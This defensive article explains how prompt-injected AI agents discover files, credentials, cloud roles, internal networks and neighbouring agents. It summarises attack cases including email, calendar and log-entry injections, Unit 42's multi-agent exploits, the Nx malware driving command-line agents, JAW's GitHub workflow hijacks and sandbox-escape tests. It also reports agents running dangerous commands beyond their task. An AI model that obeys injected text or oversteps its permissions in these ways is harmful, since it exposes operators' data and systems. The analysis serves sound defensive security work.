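# Limiting what a compromised AI agent can discover: tool, data and network restrictions

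## How an attack through a hijacked agent unfolds

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It requests an operation, reads the result and chooses the next operation, until it completes the task or stops without finishing it. Its tools are the operations it may request, such as reading a file, querying a database, sending an email or running a command on a computer. Many agents receive their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside programs, which are called servers. Each server provides tools with written descriptions of what they do, and the model reads those descriptions much as it reads everything else.

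A chatbot without tools can do little more than produce bad text, but an agent can act with whatever access its operator has granted, and anyone who can steer the agent can use that access. Outsiders usually do this through prompt injection, in which they place instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct such text, divides the model's input into a system prompt *s* from the developer, a message *u* from the user, and data *d*, which covers retrieved documents, web pages, emails and tool results. The model should obey *s* and *u* and treat *d* only as material to work on. An injection is direct if the attacker types the instructions into *u* and indirect if the attacker leaves them in *d*. An indirect injection requires no access to the system, only a page or message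 that the agent will eventually open.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from an automated attacker that the company built to find prompt injection weaknesses in its own browser agent. The attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, mistook its contents for a genuine order, and sent a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. A compromised agent is one that pursues ends its operator did not authorise, and this agent became compromised when it obeyed the email. The attacker needed no stolen password because the user had already given the agent access to the mailbox. An agent can also overstep its task with no attacker involved, and the restrictions that limit a hijacked agent apply in that case too.

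### Why defenders assume that some injections succeed

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the contents of the field separately, so that the contents are never run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Training a model to favour its real instructions, or putting markers around outside material, makes an attack harder but doesn't create that separation. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.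 OpenAI reached much the same conclusion two weeks later, and Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement in the field that the problem can be contained but, for practical purposes, not solved.

Tests confirm this, though success rates have fallen considerably. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition, run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, does better still. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded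 against it 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rates for Meta's Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 16.5% and 20.0%.

The best evidence that agents can resist prompt injection comes from browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's own documentation, which reports no successful attack in 129 test scenarios. But that result would be unsurprising even if the true success rate were 2%, and real attackers are not limited to a fixed set of scenarios. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that attackers who adapt to a published defence get past it. Even if each attempt had only a 0.2% chance of success, someone who planted equally good injections in a thousand mailboxes should expect to hijack about two agents, which is too many for an operator whose agent holds valuable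 access to ignore.

### Controls that do not depend on the model

If a model's good behaviour cannot be guaranteed by the model itself, ordinary software around it has to provide the guarantee. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker can directly use every tool the agent has, and to rely on safeguards that work the same way whatever the model outputs. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly concludes from OpenAI's results that GPT-5.6 resists direct injection better than before, but that safety against indirect injection still depends on permissions and surrounding controls.

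The oldest principle here is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. An agent that summarises invoices may read the invoice folder and has no business with the payroll. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can use, so that commands run inside it cannot touch the rest of the machine. Network traffic that leaves the agent's environment is egress, and operators commonly restrict it with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else refused. (Allowlists can cover operations as well as destinations.)

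An allowlist may give an agent more access than it appears to. If a permitted service will fetch a page or run a query for the agent, the agent can effectively reach everything that service can contact. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has high privileges and makes a request on behalf of someone with fewer. An agent can exploit a confused deputy as easily as it can be one. Tighter limits can also lower the agent's utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks it completes.

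### The seven stages

A kill chain models an attack as a series of stages, any of which a defender may interrupt. The model is useful here because, if some injections will always get in, defenders need other places to stop the attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents and other applications built on language models. The paper uses "promptware", a term in use since at least 2024, to mean prompts that behave like malware by abusing an application's permissions and functions. It divides an attack into seven stages.

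The attack begins with initial access, which is the injection itself. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. Injections can also arrive through tool descriptions. The security vendor Ox Security found prompt injection or poisoned tools in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. That figure doesn't show how common they are among MCP servers in general.

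Privilege escalation comes next. Brodt and colleagues use "privilege" for the model's willingness to do what its training or instructions tell it to refuse, so the attacker escalates by persuading the model to do it anyway, which is called jailbreaking. In a conventional attack, the intruder would instead move from an ordinary user account to an administrator's. Developers have made progress on jailbreaks. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, as significantly more robust to them than GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can skip this stage if the injected request looks like the agent's ordinary work, because an agent can forward the wrong file without breaking any rule of its training.

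The third stage is reconnaissance, or discovery, in which the agent finds out for the attacker what it can see, call and reach. Much of this is enumeration, which means listing everything of one kind, such as the files in a folder, the storage buckets in a cloud account or the hosts on a network.

The fourth stage, persistence, lets the malicious instructions outlive a single session. In the weaker form, they sit in an email or calendar entry and take effect only when the agent retrieves it. In the stronger form, they enter the assistant's long-term memory, which the application adds to every later conversation. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes a threat analyst who says that, so far, mainly security researchers have demonstrated the stronger form.

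In the next stage, command and control, the attacker sends new instructions to the compromised agent. This requires persistence and an agent that fetches material from the internet, so strict limits on outbound connections can cut off the attacker's channel. In the sixth stage, lateral movement, the attack spreads to other agents, applications, users or devices. For example, an email assistant that copies the malicious text into its outgoing mail can spread the attack to the recipients.

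The last stage of the chain is actions on objective, when the attacker does the intended harm, such as stealing data, making fraudulent payments or running hostile code. The agent's permissions limit how severe that harm can be. For data theft, Brodt and colleagues borrow three preconditions from the programmer Simon Willison: the agent reads untrusted material, has access to sensitive data, and can communicate with the outside.

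Real attacks rarely follow the whole sequence. In a 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant, researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. The instructions, which made the assistant adopt a new role, stayed in the calendar until the victim asked about upcoming meetings. The assistant then opened Zoom and streamed video of the victim. The attack included five of the stages but not reconnaissance or command and control, because the researchers already knew which assistant they were attacking and what it could open.

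### Why reconnaissance comes after entry

Reconnaissance is the first stage of the kill chain that the defence company Lockheed Martin published for conventional intrusions in 2011. The attackers study the target from outside, looking for a weak server or a gullible employee, and choose their way in accordingly. Brodt and colleagues place reconnaissance after both initial access and jailbreaking because of how injection works.

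An attacker needs little prior knowledge to get in. Someone who plants instructions on a public web page may not know which application will read them, or what files and tools that application has. Those details are available only inside the application once it reads the page, and the attacker isn't there to collect them. The injected prompt therefore has to get the model to examine its own context and tools and work out what to try next. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues write in their Lawfare essay *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) that this kind of reconnaissance depends entirely on the model's ability to reason about its surroundings. A more capable model should therefore be better at reconnaissance for an attacker who hijacks it.

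The change of order matters for defence because a hijacked agent does its reconnaissance on the company's own systems, through tool calls that the operator can remove, restrict or log. A company has little control over what strangers learn about it from outside.

An attacker who has studied a particular product can write every step into the prompt beforehand. Because such pre-planned attacks are possible, Brodt and colleagues call reconnaissance optional. In a discovery-dependent attack, the hijacked agent must learn about its surroundings before it can choose its next step.

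### What 36 incidents and studies contain

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 prominent incidents and research demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026 and marked which stages each contained. The totals below come from counting the entries in their list.

| Stage | 2023 (3 cases) | 2024 (12 cases) | 2025 to January 2026 (21 cases) | All 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
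| Privilege escalation | 2 | 11 | 20 | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Command and control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |

Attacks have grown longer. No case from 2023 had more than three stages, while 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from the last period had four or five. None had more than five. The paper's breakdown by period and the list both give a total of 22 cases with four or five stages, although the abstract says at least 21 and the introduction at least 15, which matches the last period alone. New attacks continued after the survey. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

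Brodt and colleagues list only one demonstration of reconnaissance, from August 2024, in which a prompt made the model probe its host application and choose its next step based on what it found. They call it the first to show the stage explicitly. Ben Nassi, one of the demonstration's three authors, also co-wrote the kill-chain paper, so all the survey's empirical evidence for this stage comes from a single group.

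The survey probably understates how often discovery by a hijacked agent would matter in practice, though by how much is unknown. It covers selected prominent cases rather than a representative sample, and most are attacks on a named product. A researcher who sets out to break a named product can study it in advance and script the steps. An attacker who targets many systems, or who gets into a company's private systems, can't prepare this way.

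### A stage without mitigations of its own

Schneier and colleagues end their essay by urging defenders to assume that attackers will gain initial access and to break the chain later, including by "constraining reconnaissance", but they do not explain how to do this. In their longer paper, Brodt and colleagues review 21 classes of mitigation and conclude that reconnaissance "lacks mitigations", while initial access and jailbreaking have received plenty of attention. The paper's closing list of priorities covers privilege escalation, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and final actions, but not reconnaissance.

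The finding seems too strong if taken literally to mean that defenders have nothing to constrain reconnaissance with, because the paper assigns each control only to the stage or stages it mainly serves. Least-privilege tool access, which limits the agent at each step to the tools its current sub-task requires, appears under lateral movement. So does component isolation, which puts a mediating layer between the model and sensitive data. Sandboxing appears under actions on objective, as does data minimisation, in which a trusted second model passes on only the data a task calls for. Each of these controls also limits discovery. For example, an agent cannot call a listing tool it does not have or enumerate files outside its sandbox.

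The review establishes only that none of the defences it covers has the stated purpose of hindering discovery. It reports no experiments and does not estimate how much the general controls would hinder discovery anyway.

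## What a compromised agent can find out

What a hijacked agent can learn depends on where it runs and what its work requires. For example, a cloud debugging agent's legitimate job is to find out why a system is failing, which looks a lot like reconnaissance.

### A debugging agent that reads its logs

Suppose a company runs a web application on rented cloud servers and has an agent investigate faults. The agent reads the logs (the application's record of events), looks up settings and stored files, and runs commands to test an explanation or apply a fix. When a customer types something that crashes the application, the application usually logs an error message that includes the customer's text. A customer can therefore put an instruction into the log without access to the company's cloud account. If the agent mistakes that instruction for a recommended repair when it reads the log, the customer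 has hijacked the agent.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often models follow commands injected into text they read. Its benchmark has 42 texts in the form of log entries, error reports and build output, stored as real resources in Amazon's cloud. Of these, 26 contain an injected command with a goal such as wider permissions or data theft, six contain a command that would run hostile code, and ten are harmless controls. The test agent had three tools for reading and two for running commands. The test software intercepted every command before it ran and ended the trial at the first dangerous one.

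Shah tested eight models under three sets of instructions, running each of the 32 attacks five times, for a total of 160 trials per model under each set. The standard instructions said the agent could investigate and fix issues. A second set added that it should report its findings and execute no fixes, and a third told it to execute any fix it identified. All columns below except the fourth refer to the standard instructions.

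| Model | Ran the injected command verbatim | Ran any dangerous command | Ran it verbatim when told to execute no fixes | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
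| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Six of the eight models, all but the two Claude models, ran at least one of the hostile-code commands. Attacks worked best when they imitated the company's own repair notes. GPT-4o resisted one blatant injection in all five trials but followed a disguised one in all five. Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both flagged the same texts once Shah removed the log formatting around them.

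A model that recognises an attack may still do something dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the injection in 115 of 160 trials and never ran the injected command, but it ran some other dangerous command in 31 trials. It ran none on harmless logs, so the injected text probably contributed. The evidence for this is weaker for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran dangerous commands slightly more often on the harmless logs than on the attacks. Llama ran dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless logs, and Shah points out that an agent that executes whatever it reads is dangerous even without an attacker.

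These rates may be out of date, because Shah ran the tests in April 2026 and several of the developers have since released newer models. He wrote the attacks by hand and used unvalidated pattern matching to classify commands as dangerous or safe. He describes the results as an upper bound on the impact because real debugging agents may have narrower tools, which is one of the protections he recommends.

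LogJack does not measure what a compromised agent can find out, because each attack supplies a finished command. Some of these commands name a particular role (a set of permissions) in the cloud account, which an ordinary customer would be unlikely to know. A customer who didn't know it would have to make the agent look for it first. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) describes injections that pursue goals in order, for example by finding out which tools are available and then reading files. The debugging agent could receive that sort of instruction through the same log entry, but LogJack's success rates don't apply to it. Models might follow an open-ended request less often than a ready-made command, or more often, since debugging agents normally look around anyway.

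### Reading the context and making new calls

A compromised agent can discover information passively, from the text already in the model's context, or actively, by making new tool calls. When the debugging agent reads the injected log entry, its context already contains its instructions, its tool descriptions, the engineer's request and every log it has opened. It would usually have to make a tool call to learn which storage buckets the company owns.

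The operator's software can refuse a tool call when the agent makes it, but passive discovery involves no tool call. The operator's only options there are to keep the information out of the agent's context beforehand or stop the agent from using it afterwards.

Active discovery also increases what can be discovered passively, because the result of every call enters the context. If the debugging agent opens a settings file for a legitimate reason and the file contains a database password, an injection that arrives ten minutes later can use the password without another call to find it.

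### The agent's own context

At each step, the application sends the model the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the earlier messages, so passive discovery requires only that the model run normally. This text reveals the agent's role and rules, the inputs each tool takes, and anything the user has typed or a tool has returned.

Tool descriptions are probably the most useful of these to an attacker. MITRE's *Tool Definitions*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, notes that they show which actions an attacker could take through the agent and which other resources the agent could reach. An attacker could use an email tool to send data out in the final stage of the kill chain, a tool that writes to long-term memory for persistence, and one that fetches web pages for command and control. Another entry, *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, notes that an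 attacker can simply ask the agent what tools it has.

OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of the threat model for an open-source personal agent, lists no specific mitigation for tool enumeration and rates the remaining risk as low because the tools are generally documented. That rating is reasonable for a public product, whose tools an attacker can look up anyway, but less so for a company's private agent with tools that no outsider has seen. The document rates the exposure of session data higher, at medium. OpenClaw keeps different senders' sessions apart, but data within a session is accessible by design, and the document recommends removing sensitive details from the context.

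In May 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated nine attacks on an investment assistant made of three cooperating agents. The group built and attacked the assistant on two open-source frameworks. In one attack, a compromised web page made the assistant send a summary of the user's conversation to the attacker's website. The assistant didn't have to search for anything, since the conversation was already in its context. The attack assumed that the attacker knew the web-reading tool's name and input format, which other attacks in the series extracted from the assistant.

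### The 2024 shopping chatbot

The only demonstration of reconnaissance in the survey by Brodt and colleagues relied entirely on passive discovery. In *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a laboratory shopping chatbot that turned customers' requests into database commands and ran them. The model needed to know the database's structure to write those commands, so the developer's prompt described its two tables. One contained products and their prices, and the other contained customers' names, account balances, shipping addresses and phone numbers.

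The attacker was a customer typing into the chat, so this was a direct injection. The customer sent a jailbreak followed by general questions that did not mention shopping, because the attacker was assumed to know nothing about the application. The questions led the model to work out what kind of assistant it was, what sensitive information it could reach, and what it could do to benefit the user and harm the system. The model correctly concluded that it served an online shop. It listed five possible actions, chose to change the prices, and produced a database command to cut every price by 10%.

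The model's inventory wrongly included credit card numbers, private messages and medical records, none of which appeared in the description of the database. The attack needed only the price column, which did exist. Such errors can happen in passive discovery because the model infers what it can reach from a description, whereas a successful listing call returns what is actually there.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot might not have permission to change prices in a real shop's database. This is highly relevant to a defender, because the database command was the first point at which a permission could have stopped the attack. They consider it irrelevant to their own claim that a model can work out and choose an attack on an unfamiliar application. The paper gives one worked example and no success rate, so it shows that the method is possible but not how reliable it is.

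In another attack in the same paper, the attackers already knew the internal plan of an email assistant, so they didn't need to discover anything. They wrote a message that trapped the assistant in an endless loop of checking and rewriting its reply. For both attacks, the paper proposes limiting the length of user input and the number of calls to the model, and detecting jailbreaks and prompts that copy themselves. None of these measures would reduce what the model can learn from its context. The shop could have left out the description of the tables only by redesigning the chatbot so that the model no longer wrote database commands.

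### Files, mailboxes and databases

Active discovery often begins with stored data. An agent might list the files in a folder, search a mailbox or look up the tables in a database, all of which are routine in legitimate work. The debugging agent does the same when it looks for the log of a particular crash. MITRE's *Embedded Knowledge* says that an agent's data sources may include intellectual property, customer data, internal policies and credentials, and that mapping them helps an attacker pick high-value targets.

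What a compromised agent finds out mostly helps an attacker with the last stage of the kill chain, the theft itself, but it can also help with earlier stages. Brodt and colleagues say reconnaissance may uncover places where an attack could persist, such as databases. A mailbox also contains addresses to which a malicious message could spread.

A tool can expose more than its designer intended. In the investment assistant that Unit 42 built, a flaw in the tool for viewing a customer's transactions let the researchers retrieve other customers' records with a disguised database command. A second tool returned any transaction whose number the agent supplied, without checking whose it was. Software monitoring the agent might have recognised the disguised command, but the request for a numbered transaction looked normal, and only a check on who owned the record would have stopped it.

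### The host

The host is the machine or container (an isolated compartment of a machine) where the agent's commands run. A compromised agent can list the host's processes to see which programs are running. It can also print the environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to each program. These can reveal passwords and access keys, because developers often store them there. An engineer investigating a crash might do both in the first few minutes, so neither would look odd from a debugging agent. Credentials found on the host are mainly useful for lateral movement, because they give access to other systems.

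A compromised agent may also learn from its own configuration files. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* says that these files define an agent's tools, system prompt and credentials for external services. An agent that can read them may therefore find credentials that the application never placed in its context.

An agent can also use passive discovery to learn where to look. In another attack, Unit 42 had the investment assistant's code-running tool look for credential files that a developer might have left by mistake in a folder the host shared with the container. The tool's description often includes the location of such a folder because the agent needs it for ordinary work.

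Criminals have also used agents to search hosts. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) describe one such attack in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. On 26 August 2025, someone published versions of Nx, a software build tool downloaded 4.6 million times a week, containing malware that tried to steal access tokens, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets and post them in public code repositories. According to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, the malware checked whether the developer had installed a command-line agent from Anthropic, Google or Amazon and, if so, used it to search the machine.

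According to the security company Deepwatch, the malicious script itself collected environment variables, the machine's name, its operating system and access tokens. It told the agent to search the file system for material related to cryptocurrency and private keys. Ordinary code can search a disk too, so the incident is good evidence that attackers will use agents for discovery, but weaker evidence that they need to. Brodt and colleagues' 36 cases do not include it, probably because the attack began with malicious code rather than an injected prompt. As in a prompt injection, though, the agent used its user's access to carry out instructions the user had not given.

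### Cloud accounts

A cloud account contains storage buckets, databases and servers, and the roles that determine who may use each. The debugging agent runs its commands under one of these roles. If that role has the relevant listing permissions, the agent can get the names of the buckets, servers and other roles, and find out what its own role allows.

Debugging requires looking up details of the cloud environment. One of LogJack's injected log entries reports a permission failure, which is a common fault, and an engineer would diagnose it by checking which role the application uses and what that role may do. An attacker could use the same answers to find names still needed for an attack, such as a role's name to request wider permissions for it or a bucket's name to copy its contents. Cloud discovery therefore helps an attacker both move laterally and steal data.

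An agent may also obtain the credentials for its role. Unit 42 used its assistant's code-running tool to retrieve an access token from the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal service that gives programs information about the machine they run on. An attacker with such a token can impersonate the agent or its tools. Restrictions on the agent's tools would then no longer help, because the attacker could make requests without going through the agent.

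### The internal network

Companies usually run some services that only machines on their own network can contact, such as databases and administration pages. An agent on that network can discover which addresses respond and what is running there, sometimes just by fetching web pages.

Unit 42 reached a private server through the tool that its investment assistant used to read financial news. The tool could connect to any address, so the researchers asked for a "news" page that was really on the private server, and the assistant fetched it. Unit 42 notes that an attacker could scan the internal network the same way and list what is on it. The debugging agent has even more opportunity to do this, because it can run commands and its normal work includes testing whether one server can contact another.

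Knowledge of the network mainly helps an attacker move laterally, because it gives them a list of further targets. The attacker may also learn whether the agent can contact outside addresses, which matters for command and control and for getting stolen data out.

### Other agents

Large tasks are often split between a coordinating agent and several specialist agents. The coordinator needs a description of each specialist to delegate work, so its context contains a directory of them. In its 2025 experiments, Unit 42 extracted this directory from the coordinator, then had the coordinator pass questions to the specialists to obtain their instructions and tool descriptions. Extracting the directory was passive discovery, while questioning the specialists was active because the coordinator had to send messages, which software could have blocked.

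Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, published in April 2026, shows what such an attack can lead to. The target was a demonstration application built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. In it, a supervisor agent coordinated three specialist agents, which handled energy forecasting, solar panels and peak demand. The supervisor's standard instructions told it not to disclose its tools or the other agents. The researchers asked it for general descriptions of what the other agents could do, and learned enough to infer the purpose of each. They used those descriptions to direct messages to individual agents, and obtained the purpose, inputs and outputs of the peak-demand agent's tools. They then had the solar agent open a fraudulent support ticket for a refund.

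The experiment used one model, Amazon's Nova Premier, with the default prompts and with Bedrock's protective features off. The instruction not to disclose anything failed against a politely worded request for a summary. When the researchers turned on Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks, it stopped every attack, but those attacks had been designed with the filter off. Attacks designed to get past the filter would be a harder test.

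An agent may be able to find its neighbours without a coordinator. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* summarises another Unit 42 finding from April 2026, about the starter toolkit for AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. The toolkit automatically created roles whose permissions covered the whole cloud account. An agent with such a role could invoke any other agent in the account and read and alter its memory. Reading another agent's memory is a form of discovery, and altering it would give an attacker lateral movement and persistence. Amazon replied that these roles "should never be used in a production system".

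## When denying discovery stops an attack and when it does not

A compromised agent can learn a great deal from its context, its files and the network around it. Denying it that information stops an attack only if the attack needs it. Blocking any other stage of the kill chain has the same limit. For example, turning off an assistant's long-term memory does not stop an attack that finishes within one session.

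### Known products and private environments

Blocking discovery makes no difference to a pre-planned attack, such as the calendar attack on Google Assistant, because the attacker already knows the target. An attack that depends on discovery, such as the one on the shopping chatbot, will usually fail if the agent cannot learn what it needs.

Widely used products are more vulnerable to pre-planned attacks because every customer gets nearly the same version. An attacker can install the product, learn the names of its tools and try prompts until one works. If the same prompt works on other users, the attacker can reuse it many times without repeating that effort.

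Many projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, have workflows that run an agent whenever someone reports a bug or proposes a change. They usually add the agent through a ready-made component called an action. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes JAW, a program that analyses these workflows and tries to hijack them. Out of 112,568 workflows, JAW identified 4,174 that an outsider could hijack, for example to leak credentials. These involved only 15 widely used actions, an average of roughly 280 workflows each, so an attacker who understands one popular action has a head start on hundreds of projects. The researchers tested private copies with made-up credentials, so the count doesn't show how many of the real workflows hold anything worth stealing.

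An attack on the debugging agent from the previous section is harder to prepare, because no outsider can install a copy of the company's cloud account. The cloud provider publishes the commands for listing storage buckets, but an attacker can't look up what this company calls its buckets, which role the agent runs under or which internal machines respond. An attack that targets any of these must first get the agent to find them. An agent that exceeds its task with no attacker involved also has to find out whatever isn't in its training or context.

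Many attacks probably combine preparation with some discovery. JAW's main example is an attack on Google's action for running its Gemini command-line agent. The prompt relied on detailed knowledge of the action, including which commands it permitted. But the credentials belonged to a process whose ID can change between runs, so the prompt also included an instruction to look up the ID. If the agent had been unable to inspect other programs on the machine, the attack would have failed despite the preparation. Google has since fixed the flaw.

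### A model of the effect

A simple formula shows how much an operator gains by denying discovery:

P = k·s + (1 − k)·[r·s + (1 − r)·b]

Here P is the expected attack success rate, k is the share of attacks that are pre-planned, and r is the chance that discovery works. An attack succeeds with probability s if the attacker or the hijacked agent has the necessary knowledge, and with probability b if neither does.

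The first term covers pre-planned attacks, which succeed at rate s however well the operator blocks discovery. The second covers attacks that depend on discovery. The agent finds what it needs with probability r, and the attack then succeeds at rate s. Otherwise the attacker has to guess, and the attack succeeds at the lower rate b.

Suppose s is 0.5, b is 0.05, and new restrictions cut r from 0.9 to 0.2. If 60% of attacks are pre-planned, P falls from 48% to 36%. If only 10% are, P falls from 46% to 18%. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

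Rearranging the formula gives the fall in P as (1 − k) × (s − b) × the fall in r. In the example this is 0.4 × 0.45 × 0.7, or about 13 percentage points, when most attacks are pre-planned, and 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.7, or about 28 points, when few are. Because the three factors multiply, the restrictions achieve little if nearly all attacks are pre-planned, if knowledge hardly improves an attacker's chances, or if the restrictions hardly hinder discovery. When 60% of attacks are pre-planned, P would still be 32% even if discovery never worked. In practice r is unlikely to reach zero, because a compromised agent can still read its own context.

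The value of k is hard to estimate for a real operator. In the survey by Brodt and colleagues, 35 of the 36 cases contained no reconnaissance, which would put k at 97%. But most of those cases were attacks on named products, so a company whose agent works only on private systems should expect a lower k.

The model also omits attackers who change strategy. If discovery stops working, some of them will study their targets beforehand. If this raised k from 0.1 to 0.6 while the restrictions cut r to 0.2, P would fall only from 46% to 36%, and the operator would lose most of the expected benefit. Attackers can also keep guessing. With b at 0.05, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of at least one success.

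### What knowledge is worth to an attacker

The model assumes a large gap between s and b. A few experiments have tested how much an attacker benefits from knowledge, but they differ in the kind of knowledge they provided.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases, in which agents handle office work, workplace chat, travel bookings and banking. The standard attack is an injected message claiming that the agent must do something important before it starts the user's task. The researchers varied how this message addressed the model and the user, with GPT-4o as the agent.

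| Names in the injected message | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither (only "the model" and "the user") | 45.8% |
| Correct user | 46.1% |
| Correct model | 44.8% |
| Correct user and model | 47.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% |

Including both correct names raised the attack's success rate by 1.9 percentage points, or about 12 of the 629 cases, which could easily be chance. A wrong name cut the success rate by half. An attacker who doesn't know the names can leave them out, so an operator would gain almost nothing by hiding them. The wording of the message mattered more. Using the most effective of four messages for each task raised the success rate by another 10%.

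The rates are now mainly of historical interest, since current models follow far fewer injections than GPT-4o did. The test has a more basic limitation as evidence about discovery, because the researchers did not compare an attacker who knew the environment with one who had to explore it. Knowing a name only makes the message more convincing. In every version, the attacker already had a specific goal, such as sending a particular security code to an outside address, and the researchers had placed the message where the agent would read it.

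*ToolTweak* (2025) studies an attacker who offers a tool and rewrites its name and description so that agents choose it over its competitors. An attacker who could see all the competing tools got the agent to choose the attacker's tool 81.6% of the time, compared with about 73% for an attacker who could see only one. Giving the attacker ten example user requests instead of two raised the rate from about 74% to the same 81.6%. More knowledge helped, but attackers who knew much less still succeeded almost three times in four. The researchers ran these comparisons on DeepSeek, partly because it was very susceptible to the attack, so attackers may need more knowledge to succeed as often against other models.

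Knowledge and persistence can also help with technically harder attacks. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that hints and larger search budgets helped some models break out of the sandboxes in its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench.

The JAW study comes closest to measuring the gap in the model. Before it attacks, JAW works out which event starts the agent, how an outsider's text will appear in the prompt, and what the agent can do. For the last of these, it collects the tool descriptions sent to the model, then makes test calls to see which tools the software actually permits, because the software may refuse to run a described tool or may run it only on certain files. Fendley and colleagues call the result a capability profile.

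The evaluation ran JAW with and without this profile on three GitHub actions, each with three models. Each of the nine combinations got three trials of up to ten attempts. With the profile, JAW succeeded in all nine. Without it, JAW failed in four, and in the other five it needed an average of 6.4 attempts instead of 4.5.

Even without the profile, JAW got the models to attempt a risky tool call involving sensitive information in all nine combinations. In four of them, however, it never found a call that also got past the software's restrictions and achieved its goal. This may explain why knowledge helped the attacker so much more here than in AgentDojo, where it could only make a message more persuasive. A hijacked agent can gather the kind of knowledge in JAW's profile through reconnaissance.

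The experiment was small, and it does not show that a profile is always necessary. Three of the four failures involved an action called ask-bonk, which has few software restrictions. For comparison, Fendley and colleagues used a simpler search method, which hijacked ask-bonk with all three models without JAW's preparatory analysis. However, JAW could learn from each failed attempt, which an outsider attacking a private system often could not. A single blind attempt would probably succeed less often.

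JAW did worst when it had to work out which event would start the agent, failing in eight of the nine combinations. But the paper is inconsistent about whether that version also lacked the other two kinds of knowledge. Either way, an attacker needs to know the starting event to get in, so restricting what a hijacked agent can discover would not hide that event.

### The objection that this is only obscurity

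Security engineers distrust "security through obscurity", which is protection that lasts only as long as attackers don't know how a system works. Such secrets tend to leak, and the defender may not notice when they do. An operator who denies discovery could be accused of relying on obscurity, because anyone who learns the right names another way can still make the agent do all the same damage.

Hiding a resource from an agent does not stop an attacker who already knows its name. Suppose a debugging agent's role can list and read all of a company's storage buckets, including one that holds payroll records. If the operator removes only the permission to list buckets, the agent can no longer find the payroll bucket that way, but it can still copy the bucket if an injected instruction contains the name. If the operator instead removes the permission to read the payroll bucket, the cloud provider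 will refuse the request even if the agent has the correct name.

An operator can delete a tool's description so that the model never sees it, but the software that runs the agent's calls may still accept a call to that tool. If so, an attacker who knows the tool's name and inputs can put them in the injection. The operator also has to make the software refuse the call.

In the model, hiding a resource lowers r, and removing the authority to use it lowers s. The table compares the two using the same illustrative numbers as before.

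| Restriction | P if 60% of attacks are pre-planned | P if 10% are pre-planned |
|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0.5, r = 0.9) | 48% | 46% |
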